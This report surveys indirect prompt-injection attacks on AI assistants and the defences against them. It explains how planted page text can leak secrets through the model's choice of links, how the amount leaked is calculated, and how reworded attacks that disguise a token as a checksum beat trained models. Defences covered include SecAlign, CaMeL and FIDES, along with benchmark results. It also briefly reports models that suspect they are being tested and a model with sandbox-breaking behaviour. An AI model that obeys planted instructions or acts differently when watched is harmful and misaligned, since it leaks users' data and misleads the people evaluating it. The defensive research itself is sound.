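In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network" during this browsing. An attacker who has published a page for every letter learns nothing from which pages the model opens, because no request reaches the attacker's server.

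OpenAI introduced the mode for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It recommends the mode for people at unusual risk, such as executives, and considers it unnecessary for most users. The mode turns off deep research, agent mode, file downloads and most images in ChatGPT's answers. If the manager types the supplier's address, she gets either a stored copy, which may be out of date, or nothing. A page behind a login or published that morning would probably be missing.

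The guarantee covers only browsing, and data can leave the product in other ways. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to connected services, and changes to them, where these conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay available. OpenAI advises them not to allow an action if an outsider might see its result, as happened when Gemini copied private appointments into a calendar event that an attacker could read. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its network access. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat, and planted text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. OpenAI therefore does not promise that data can never leak.

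Willison (2026) approves of the mode because it relies on fixed restrictions rather than on an AI system that judges each request and that an attacker might also deceive. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined attacker. Rehberger's objection supports that inference, since the default rule still lets ChatGPT contact an attacker's indexed pages.

The four rules treat the same address differently.

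| Address | List of trusted sites | OpenAI's default rule | Anthropic's rule | Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by the user | Opens if the site is listed | Opens | Opens | Stored copy, if there is one |
| Linked from a fetched page | Opens if the site is listed | Opens if the crawler has seen it | Opens by default for developers, but not in the Claude app | Stored copy, if there is one |
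| Composed by the model from private data | Opens if the site is listed | Warning, or the model tries another site | Does not open | No request |
| One of many that an attacker published in advance | Opens if a listed site hosts it or forwards to it | Opens if the crawler has seen it | Opens if a search returned it | No request |

### How much a choice of pages reveals

The amount of data that leaks through the choice of pages depends on how many pages the attacker has. If a rule lets the assistant open any of *k* pages on the attacker's site, each request reveals which of them the model chose. That is at most log₂ *k* bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. To send one of *N* possible messages, the model needs at least this many requests, rounded up:

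*r* = log₂ *N* / log₂ *k*

A 12-letter name has *N* = 26¹² possible values, or about 56 bits. With 26 pages, one for each letter, each request carries 4.7 bits, so the model needs 12 requests. With 676 pages, one for each pair of letters, it needs six requests of 9.4 bits each. With 17,576 pages, one for each group of three letters, it needs four. At the speed Tencent measured, 12 requests take 12 to 24 seconds.

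An attacker often needs much less, because real names are not random letters. With 1,000 pages, one for each of 1,000 common first names, an attacker could learn which of those names the user has from a single request. If the supplier wants to know whether the manager would accept its current price, one page is enough. The model opens it if the answer is yes and does nothing if the answer is no.

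Sending a 30,000-character contract one character at a time would take 30,000 requests and at least eight hours. Provenance rules therefore protect whole documents well, but as long as the assistant makes live requests to pages an attacker controls, they can only slow the theft of a name, a key or a price.

The formula gives the fewest requests an attacker could need, assuming the model makes no mistakes. A larger set of pages requires longer instructions, and the model has to apply them correctly every time. In Lan and colleagues' tests, splitting a key into just four pieces made the attack less reliable.

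### Blocking repeat visits

Rehberger proposes that an assistant should not request the same address twice in one session. Alternatively, the provider could keep each page for a few minutes and use the stored copy if the model requests it again. Either way, the attacker's server would receive only the first request for each address. If the attacker used one page per letter, the name "Anna" would arrive as "an". Rehberger had not checked whether OpenAI already does this. Tenable's researchers noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT answered from a stored copy when they asked again about an address it had already opened.

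The proposal would rarely inconvenience users, since few people need a page fetched twice within a few minutes. It would stop the simplest version of the attack, but ZombieAgent had already avoided the problem by using a separate page for each letter in each position, so "n" in second place and "n" in third place have different addresses. For a 12-letter name, the attacker then needs 312 pages instead of 26, but still makes 12 requests. The proposal would not have affected Paul's method, because each address contained all the letters chosen so far and so never repeated.

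In theory, a ban on opening the same page twice only slightly reduces how much data can leak, even if the attacker has only 26 pages. Opening 12 different pages in a chosen order can convey about 52 bits, compared with 56 when repeats are allowed. However, the model would need a more complicated code than one page per letter, which makes mistakes more likely.

A cap on the number of requests limits the leak more directly. Lan and colleagues recommend a cap for each session, along with checks for patterns across several requests. Anthropic's developer tool offers a cap but sets none by default. With a cap of five requests and 676 available pages, an attacker could learn at most ten letters. That cap would suit a chat in which the manager checks one supplier's terms, but not a deep-research tool that opens hundreds of pages. A cap for each website would interfere less with research, although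 an attacker could spread the pages over several domains.

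## Training and filtering models to ignore planted instructions

Address rules limit what an assistant can send once a page has deceived it. To help prevent the deception, providers train models to give page text less authority, mark that text so the model can tell it from the user's, and screen pages before the model reads them. These defences often greatly reduce an attack's success rate, but results for the same defence vary widely with the wording of the attack.

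### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers train a model to rank instructions on a web page below the provider's and the user's by giving it examples in which the page contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes SecAlign, a published training method that rewards the model for answers that resist the planted instruction. The trained model still takes in the same context and writes an ordinary answer, so the user may not be able to tell from the answer whether the model ignored an instruction or followed one.

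This works well on familiar kinds of attack. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) compared defences on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Most of the planted instructions told the model to do a different task, such as classifying a text, and no private data was at stake. The model followed them in 17% to 33% of cases without a defence, depending on the test set, and in 0% to 7% with SecAlign.

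Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested SecAlign on an agent that summarises a web page while holding a made-up secret token, which it may send to only one trusted address. The attacker controls only the page, and the agent's tools record what it tries to send without sending anything. SecAlign stopped the kind of attack it was designed for. An order to ignore earlier instructions and print a phrase worked 20 times out of 20 on the undefended model and never on the trained one. But when the page presented the token as a routine part of the job, such as a checksum to add to the summary, the trained model leaked it in 32.5% of runs, compared with 21.2% for the undefended model. Identical runs differed by up to 13 percentage points, so SecAlign probably didn't make leaks more common, but there is no sign that it reduced them.

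The same weakness appeared in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with no such addition. It resisted all ten types of openly worded attack in the study across 200 runs. Rahman and Kim reworded one of these attacks in seven ways that made the leak look like normal data handling. Two of the new versions succeeded every time, and the average success rate across all eight wordings, including the original, was 40%. Ranking instructions helps only if the model recognises the planted sentence as an instruction from the page, and GPT-4o seems to have read these sentences as details of the user's task.

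Rahman and Kim also found that the attack failed whenever the page called the token a credential. Zenity Labs had exploited the same behavior by describing an access token to Cursor without naming it.

### Marking page text as data

A developer who can't retrain a model can change the text it receives. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, puts markers around untrusted text, adds a mark throughout it, or encodes it. The model is supposed to treat any text in that form as data rather than instructions. An attacker could write a fake closing marker into the page, so some developers use a random sequence as the marker that outsiders can't guess.

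The effect of marking the text varies between test sets. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, markers around the text cut the attack success rate from 32.5% to 11.7% on one set but only from 24.1% to 22.4% on another. Random sequences cut the rate from 21.3% to 2.1% on a third set, but on a fourth, made of maths problems, the rate rose from 17.2% to 26.6%. A random marker prevents forgery but works only if the model acts on it, and Lan and colleagues' small agent ignored such tags completely.

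Developers can also tell the model what it must not do, and a few words in that instruction can completely change the result. Rahman and Kim gave GPT-4o different instructions about the token and tested each one against the reworded attacks.

| Instruction about the token | Runs in which the token leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 38.1% |
| Keep it confidential | 31.9% |
| Do not sign, encode, log, append or transmit it "in any form" | 0% (of 120) |
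| The same kinds of behaviour, without "in any form" | 48.8% (of 80) |

The ordinary confidentiality instruction made almost no difference. The longer one stopped every attack, but only when it included its catch-all phrase. Rahman and Kim could not tell whether that phrase would also stop new kinds of attack, because the ones they wrote failed even against the ordinary instruction. They call this defence the cheapest and least dependable they tested.

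A stern instruction may also make a model more suspicious in general without making it better at spotting attacks. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects for 13 models that had to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They measured how well a model tells them apart as

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

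Here *H* is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, *F* is the share of harmless ones it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a *d′* of about 2.6. If a new instruction raises those rates to 97% and 25%, the model looks safer, but *d′* is still about 2.6.

Instructions mostly changed how willing the models were to refuse and had a much smaller effect on *d′*, which depended mainly on which model was tested. This evidence is indirect, because refusing a harmful request is a different task from ignoring planted text. If the result also holds for planted text, telling the assistant to distrust web pages could make it disregard the supplier's real rule about reporting damage within seven days.

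### Building the mark into the model

Zhang and colleagues moved the mark from the text into the model's own arithmetic. When a model processes a token, a calculation called attention gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes. Normally the weight depends only on content. In their provenance-aware transformer, published in September 2026, it also depends on where the two tokens came from:

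*a*ᵢⱼ = **q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

The first term is the usual score. The vectors **q**ᵢ and **k**ⱼ, each of length *d*, represent the current token and the earlier one. The labels *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ record whether each token came from the provider's instructions, the assistant's own text, the user and other trusted material, or an untrusted source. *B* is a small table of adjustments that starts at zero, except for a large negative number wherever the assistant's or the user's text attends to untrusted text. Because the model converts scores to weights exponentially, lowering a score by 5 reduces the weight to under 1% of its previous size, before the model rescales the weights to add up to one.

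As in ASIDE, a page's author cannot forge the labels. On test sets unlike the training data, the altered Llama model followed planted instructions in at most 0.03% of cases. Zhang and colleagues also attacked it with software that had full access to its internal values and searched for text that would get through. One method succeeded against the ordinary model in 50.7% of cases and against the altered one in 1.4%. A second method's success rate fell from 48.4% to 1.6%, though the paper elsewhere gives the lower figure as 0.9%. That method still succeeded in 19.7% of cases against a model trained on the same examples without the new architecture, which is good evidence that the architecture itself contributes.

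The model suppresses everything labeled untrusted, including the supplier's delivery terms, which is a serious problem for an assistant whose job is to read web pages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest finer labels. Their training examples avoided the problem because they labeled only the planted instruction as untrusted and the passage around it as trusted. In a real application, nobody has marked which sentence on a page is hostile. The altered Llama model roughly matched the original in tests of general usefulness, but those tests used everyday requests, not questions about untrusted pages. The design would suit a product that can tell trusted documents from untrusted ones and needs little from the untrusted ones.

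### Scanning pages with a classifier

A classifier takes in a page and returns a verdict, or a score that the application compares with a threshold. The application can then drop the page, remove the suspicious passage or warn the user. Classifiers vary widely in accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, PromptGuard missed between 28% and 54% of planted instructions, depending on the test set, while PromptLocate missed between 0% and 8%.

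A classifier has an easier task than the assistant because it only has to judge the page. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini whether each page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It caught all 80 of the reworded attacks, including those that worked every time on the larger GPT-4o, and flagged no clean pages. But the question described the attack, so Rahman and Kim treat 100% as an upper limit. Such a classifier would have much less to detect in a page that misstates a company's approval procedure without mentioning secrets. OpenAI finds that commercial filters usually miss this kind of developed attack.

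False alarms are a problem even when a classifier rarely makes mistakes, because so few pages contain an attack. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000. Suppose a classifier catches all of them and wrongly flags 0.6% of harmless pages. Among 1.24 million pages, it would flag 10 with planted instructions and about 7,400 without. If a provider warned users about every flagged page, more than 99.8% of the warnings would be false. The provider could raise the threshold for flagging a page to reduce false alarms, but the classifier would then miss more attacks.

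### Screening search results

When the assistant finds its own pages, the provider can screen them before they enter the context. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, most of whom work at Google, tested such a screen in November 2026. It takes in the 100 best search results for a question and passes the first ten acceptable ones to the model. Each result receives a risk score:

*s* = σ(*b* + β₁*r* + β₂*a* + β₃*i* + β₄*ar* + β₅*ir*)

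Here *r* measures how relevant the page appears, *a* measures signs that someone has manipulated its ranking, such as repeated search terms, and *i* measures how much its wording resembles planted instructions. The last two terms let the model weigh *a* and *i* differently on pages that rank well. The β values and *b* are learned in training, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold so that the screen withheld fewer than 0.5% of clean results on a calibration set.

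Without the screen, the planted page was among the ten results that reached the model in 85% to 94% of cases, depending on the search method. With the screen, it was among them in 14% to 16%. The ranking of clean results hardly changed. The screen wrongly withheld 0.59% to 0.65% of them, slightly more than intended, which would be about two pages in a research task covering 300. "Doorway" pages, which begin with a summary written for one particular question, still got through about 22% of the time. Under one search method, half the pages whose planted instruction resembled an ordinary question about sentiment also got through.

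The screen reduces the number of hostile pages a model reads, but the study doesn't show that it reduces successful attacks. In a follow-up test, it removed 83 of 104 planted pages. However, the two small models tested had no confirmed case of obeying a planted instruction even when they read all 104, so the test couldn't show a reduction in attacks. The test also used scientific abstracts instead of the live web, and the planted pages were built in the same four ways as those in training.

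Screening suits deep research better than it suits a notebook. If the screen withholds one of several hundred search results, another page probably has the same information. But if the purchasing manager pastes her supplier's web address into a notebook and the screen withholds that page, she can't get the comparison she asked for.

### What current models score

The most widely quoted measurements come from Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The company runs a contest site where more than 23,000 people look for ways to break AI models, and it builds tests from what they find (Gray Swan, 2026). Its indirect injection benchmark has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer screen, according to TechFeed. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart helped develop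 the benchmark.

Anthropic used this benchmark in Claude Opus 5's system card, which describes the model's safety tests. The July 2026 figures below come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Gray Swan published the December figures in its public tracker, and they appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

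| Model | Published | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | – | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | July 2026 | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | – | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | – | 2.5% |
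| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | – | 94.3% |

In December, Google led at 2.3%, and Anthropic's models came close behind Google's two. But Opus 5 had already reached 2.0% in July, and Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the same benchmark. This suggests that the test changed in between or that the tracker covers different models, so the two sets of rows are not safe to compare. Within each set, the differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model.

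OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Its failure rate was therefore hundreds of times higher for indirect attacks, in which the instruction arrives through outside content such as a web page.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had got through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

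Few of these tests resemble a user adding a web page to a notebook. The closest is Anthropic's test of browser agents, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, a model that fails 2.3% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing all 129. Chen and colleagues note that the standard academic benchmarks use fixed, invented material such as mock web pages and inboxes. Their tool inserts attacks into live pages as an agent loads them, so a company can test its assistant on the sites its staff use.

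The finished product can also behave differently from the model inside it. Rahman and Kim put some of their reworded attacks on public pages and asked ChatGPT to summarise them. None of the 48 valid trials leaked the secret, although some of these wordings had worked every time on GPT-4o directly. OpenAI may use a different model, a filter or stricter instructions in ChatGPT, but the test doesn't show which of these explains the difference. With only 48 trials, the true leak rate could be as high as 7.4%. Rahman and Kim also checked only ChatGPT's reply for the secret, not the other ways it could leak.

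Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A model that recognises an artificial web page as a test might resist a planted instruction there but follow the same instruction on a real supplier's site.

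### When the attacker adapts

Most of these tests use attacks written in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that such tests overstate protection, because a real attacker can study a defence and design an attack for it. They tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks worked more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

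Rahman and Kim's results show that an attacker may need little tuning. They wrote five versions of the page that disguised the token as a checksum, and the versions' success rates against GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100%. A randomly chosen version worked 52% of the time on average, but an attacker who tried three would find at least one that worked in 96% of cases. The success rate in a fixed test therefore depends heavily on which versions the testers wrote. The most successful version matters more to a developer than the average, because an attacker will publish only the page that worked.

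Fifteen attempts is also a low limit. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant, 839 people submitted 208,095 different attacks, or about 248 each. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says that attackers now use long passages resembling computer code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark to have broken through Gemini 4 Carbon. It sets agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the attackers' goals include data theft. Gray Swan's 2.5% result contradicts PromptArmor's claim, but both show that the best-defended models still fail on some attacks.

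A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker eventually beats it. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success has to reach 14 victims if each attempt works 20% of the time, and about 1,500 if it works 0.2% of the time. Each extra attempt takes little effort to send, but it gives the provider another chance to notice. Finding a new trick is also harder than rewording an old one. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pages around fresh excuses for sending the token, and none of them worked in 130 runs. When they put some of the same excuses into a page layout that had already succeeded, one worked 60% of the time.

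Providers can also adapt by retraining their models on the attacks they discover, while a published defence stays the same as researchers attack it. Gray Swan's current benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had become almost perfect. Some of Anthropic's own tests now let attackers adapt. Digital Applied (2026) reports that attackers who adjusted their approach, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded against Fable 5 in coding tasks 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. This is much better evidence of robustness than a fixed test, but it covers coding, not reading web pages.

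Success rates for repeated attempts also show that the model's failures are concentrated in particular cases. When Opus 4.6 used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time on average, but in about a fifth of cases none of 200 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded in each case. Some situations are therefore much safer than the average suggests, and others are much more dangerous.

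### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose a hostile page steals data 1% of the time when a model reads it, and one user in 1,000 encounters such a page each year. An individual's chance of losing data this way is then one in 100,000 a year. A service with a billion users would see 10,000 thefts a year, or about 27 a day. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about three a day. Individual users would not notice the difference, but the provider would have 9,000 fewer incidents a year.

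Attackers, like the provider, often deal with many users at once. Someone collecting passwords or access keys doesn't care whose they are and can accept 99 failures for each success. But a supplier that wants one particular manager's prices has only one target, so a 1% attack success rate protects that manager much better than it protects the public as a whole.

As with the notebooks, the thefts could also come all at once. The average would still be 1% if one page in 100 always worked and the others never did, and Rahman and Kim's results look more like that. If the page that always works reached all million people in the example, there would be a million thefts unless the provider noticed and blocked it first.

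## Product designs that keep untrusted pages away from private data

Training and filters make a hostile page less likely to deceive the model, but attackers keep finding wording that works. Some designers therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow a hostile page's instructions, and they build the product so that when this happens, the model cannot reach private data or has nowhere to send it. Web browsers have restricted code from untrusted sites in a similar way since the 1990s.

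### The same-origin policy

Most web pages contain code that runs in the visitor's browser. If the purchasing manager is signed in to her bank in one tab and opens a hostile page in another, that page's code can make her browser contact the bank, but the browser's same-origin policy stops the code from reading the reply. Under this policy, code from one origin (a protocol such as HTTPS, a host name and a port number) cannot read data from another unless the other site permits it. Chrome adds Site Isolation, which runs pages from different sites in separate processes, so a bug that one page exploits is less likely to expose another page's data.

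The browser only compares origins, which a page's author cannot change by writing persuasively, so it does not have to determine whether a page is hostile.

An assistant that reads both tabs undoes this protection. The hostile page still cannot read the bank's page, but the model can, and text planted on the hostile page can direct the model to copy the balance into a form on the attacker's site. The same-origin policy does not block this, because the user's own agent may read one page and type into another. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that an attacker who takes over an unrestricted agent has in effect bypassed Site Isolation, putting data on every signed-in site at risk. Brave's attack on the AI browser Fellou worked this way. A notebook removes a similar barrier between documents. A supplier's page could never read a contract on the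 manager's computer, but a model that reads both can copy text from the contract into an answer the page has influenced.

### Google's limits on Chrome's agent

Parker, a member of Chrome's security team, describes how Google planned to restore some of this separation for the Gemini agent in Chrome. For each task, a gating function picks the relevant origins and sorts them into read-only and read-writable sets. The agent can read pages from both sets but can click and type only on read-writable pages. Chrome withholds content from all other origins, including advertisements embedded in a page the agent is reading.

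Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to copy delivery terms from a supplier's site into her company's purchasing system. The agent is allowed only to read the supplier's site, but it can also type into the purchasing system. It has no access to her webmail, which is open in a third tab. Text planted on the supplier's page could not make the agent read her mail, and the agent could send what it had read only to the purchasing system.

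The gating function receives no web content, so a page cannot influence it directly. Google also added a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered text. After a veto, the agent must plan again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. Chrome also limits model-generated URLs to known public ones, much as OpenAI does.

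This works best when the agent does not need to write to the hostile site. If the manager wants it to fill in the supplier's order form, that site has to be read-writable, and text planted there could get the agent to enter the contract price in the comments box. The critic might catch this, but it is also a model and could be fooled too. Permissions set by site are also coarse. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that restrictions by host cannot distinguish between operations on the same site, such as reading a forum and posting to it. Its system, COBRA, can do so with an approved map of what each site lets a visitor do.

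The first version of Google's design tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but not yet what it could read. Google gives no success rates for the design, though it offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of its boundaries.

### One model that reads and another that acts

Parker traces the critic partly to an earlier proposal. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, suggested splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If the manager asks for a summary of a supplier's page, the process runs as follows:

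1. The controller gives her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the page. The controller fetches it and stores the text under a label, such as VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The controller tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the controller puts the summary on the manager's screen.

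The privileged model handles the labels and never receives the page's text, so planted text cannot make it send an email. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories and the controller can check that its answer is on the list before passing it on. The design also bans images and links in answers unless they lead to approved sites.

An attacker can still trick the user into leaking data herself. Planted text could make the quarantined model print private data in encoded form and suggest that she paste it into a website to get a funny picture. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets page text reach the privileged model defeats the protection.

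Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found another gap, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and adds that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, and text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan with one wrong value and sends the document to the attacker.

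### CaMeL

DeepMind's own system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where each value comes from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. Special software runs the program and records each value's origin and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. Before each use of a tool, the software applies a policy, such as a rule that email may go only to trusted recipients. Bob's address came from the notes, which an outsider may have edited, so the software can ask the user before it sends anything.

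CaMeL applies its policies at each step while the program runs, so a long task can fail near the end. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program starts. It converts the program into a simplified map of every path the program could take, and a tool called a model checker tests whether any of those paths breaks a rule. If one does, the privileged model receives a description of that path and revises the plan. The check makes no tool calls, but it simplifies loops and so rejects some safe plans.

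CaMeL's protection depends on tracking private data completely, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two gaps. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as private when the program changes it. If the balance isn't low, the variable still counts as public, and its "yes" reveals that the balance isn't low. The other gap is in the ordinary code around CaMeL, which retries a plan after a policy blocks it. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and with enough retries an attacker could collect the whole secret.

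A further gap appears when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected with CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of the applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so it wrote to Julie and also emailed the outsider.

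The researchers propose sending untrusted text between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner cannot read. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channel. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channel, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

### Labels that follow the data

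Microsoft's FIDES uses similar machinery but lets the planning model read more. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label is

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

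The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into one that keeps the restrictions of both. Combining trusted and untrusted data produces untrusted data, and only people allowed to read both sources may read the result. If three people may read the manager's contract and anyone may read the supplier's page, a comparison of the two is untrusted text that only those three people may read.

FIDES then lets the agent take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to the decision. It lets the agent send data out only if everyone who would receive it is on the list of readers. The software that checks these rules is separate from the model, and its checks do not depend on how persuasive a page is.

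FIDES hides a result from the planning model only when reading it would make the context less trusted. If the plan depends on something in a hidden page, a quarantined model can read the page and answer in a fixed format. For example, the planner can ask whether an email contains a meeting request and receive only a yes or no. A hostile email can make that answer false, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction. The planner may also read the hidden text in full, after which FIDES treats the context as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

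The labels cover data that the agent copies directly into an action, but not what an observer can infer from the order in which the agent uses its tools. Attackers spelled out secrets this way, through the agent's choice of links. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every outside action once the agent had read something private.

### Security and completed tasks

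Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated workplaces, travel bookings, banking and Slack channels. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. The last four columns show the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
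| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The counts of successful attacks leave out cases that the researchers read and judged harmless or wrongly scored. FIDES stopped every attack but completed only about half as many banking and Slack tasks as the unprotected agent. Many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which FIDES is meant to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o mixing up the hidden variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

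The zero is more meaningful than a zero from a trained model, because rewording an attack does not change a label. But it depends on correct labels. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses, so they knew in advance where hostile text could appear. A provider labelling a company's mail and files would have to guess where it could appear.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that designs like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it gives the protected agent no human help but assumes that someone approves everything the ordinary agent wants to do.

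*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) uses a gateway that keeps private data outside the model and gives the model only a reference number and a short summary. The model can plan to send "invoice 42" to an approver without having the invoice itself, and separate software inserts the real document when it sends the message. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded in 0.64% of 629 trials, compared with 31.48% for an ordinary agent. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 68.

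SecureClaw's summaries can still reveal private details, since each can include up to 512 characters from a text field, which is enough for a contract price. On AgentLeak, a benchmark that also counts secrets passed between cooperating agents, SecureClaw leaked something in 3.23% of runs, compared with 93.95% for the ordinary agent.

Garby and colleagues built an agent whose label tracking comes with computer-checked proofs. It resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policies switched off. Switching those policies on halved CaMeL's score.

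Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at each page before deciding what to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the privileged model wrote a plan in advance, with a branch for every situation it could foresee. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

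A hostile page could not add a step to the agent's plan, but it could influence which branch the agent took. Nearly every plan includes a step to close cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent followed its plan correctly by clicking the notice, which took it to the attacker's site.

### Simpler patterns and the Rule of Two

A product with a narrow job can use a simpler design. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe while they depend on current language models. They advise restricting an agent once it has read untrusted text, so that the text cannot trigger any consequential action, and describe six ways to do this.

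| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the model, unless the user pastes it in |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a value that software can check | Misreport its own document |
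| Dual model | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model acts | Change values that the privileged model passes on unread |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change values inside the program's steps |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the answer if it arrives in a fetched page instead of the request |

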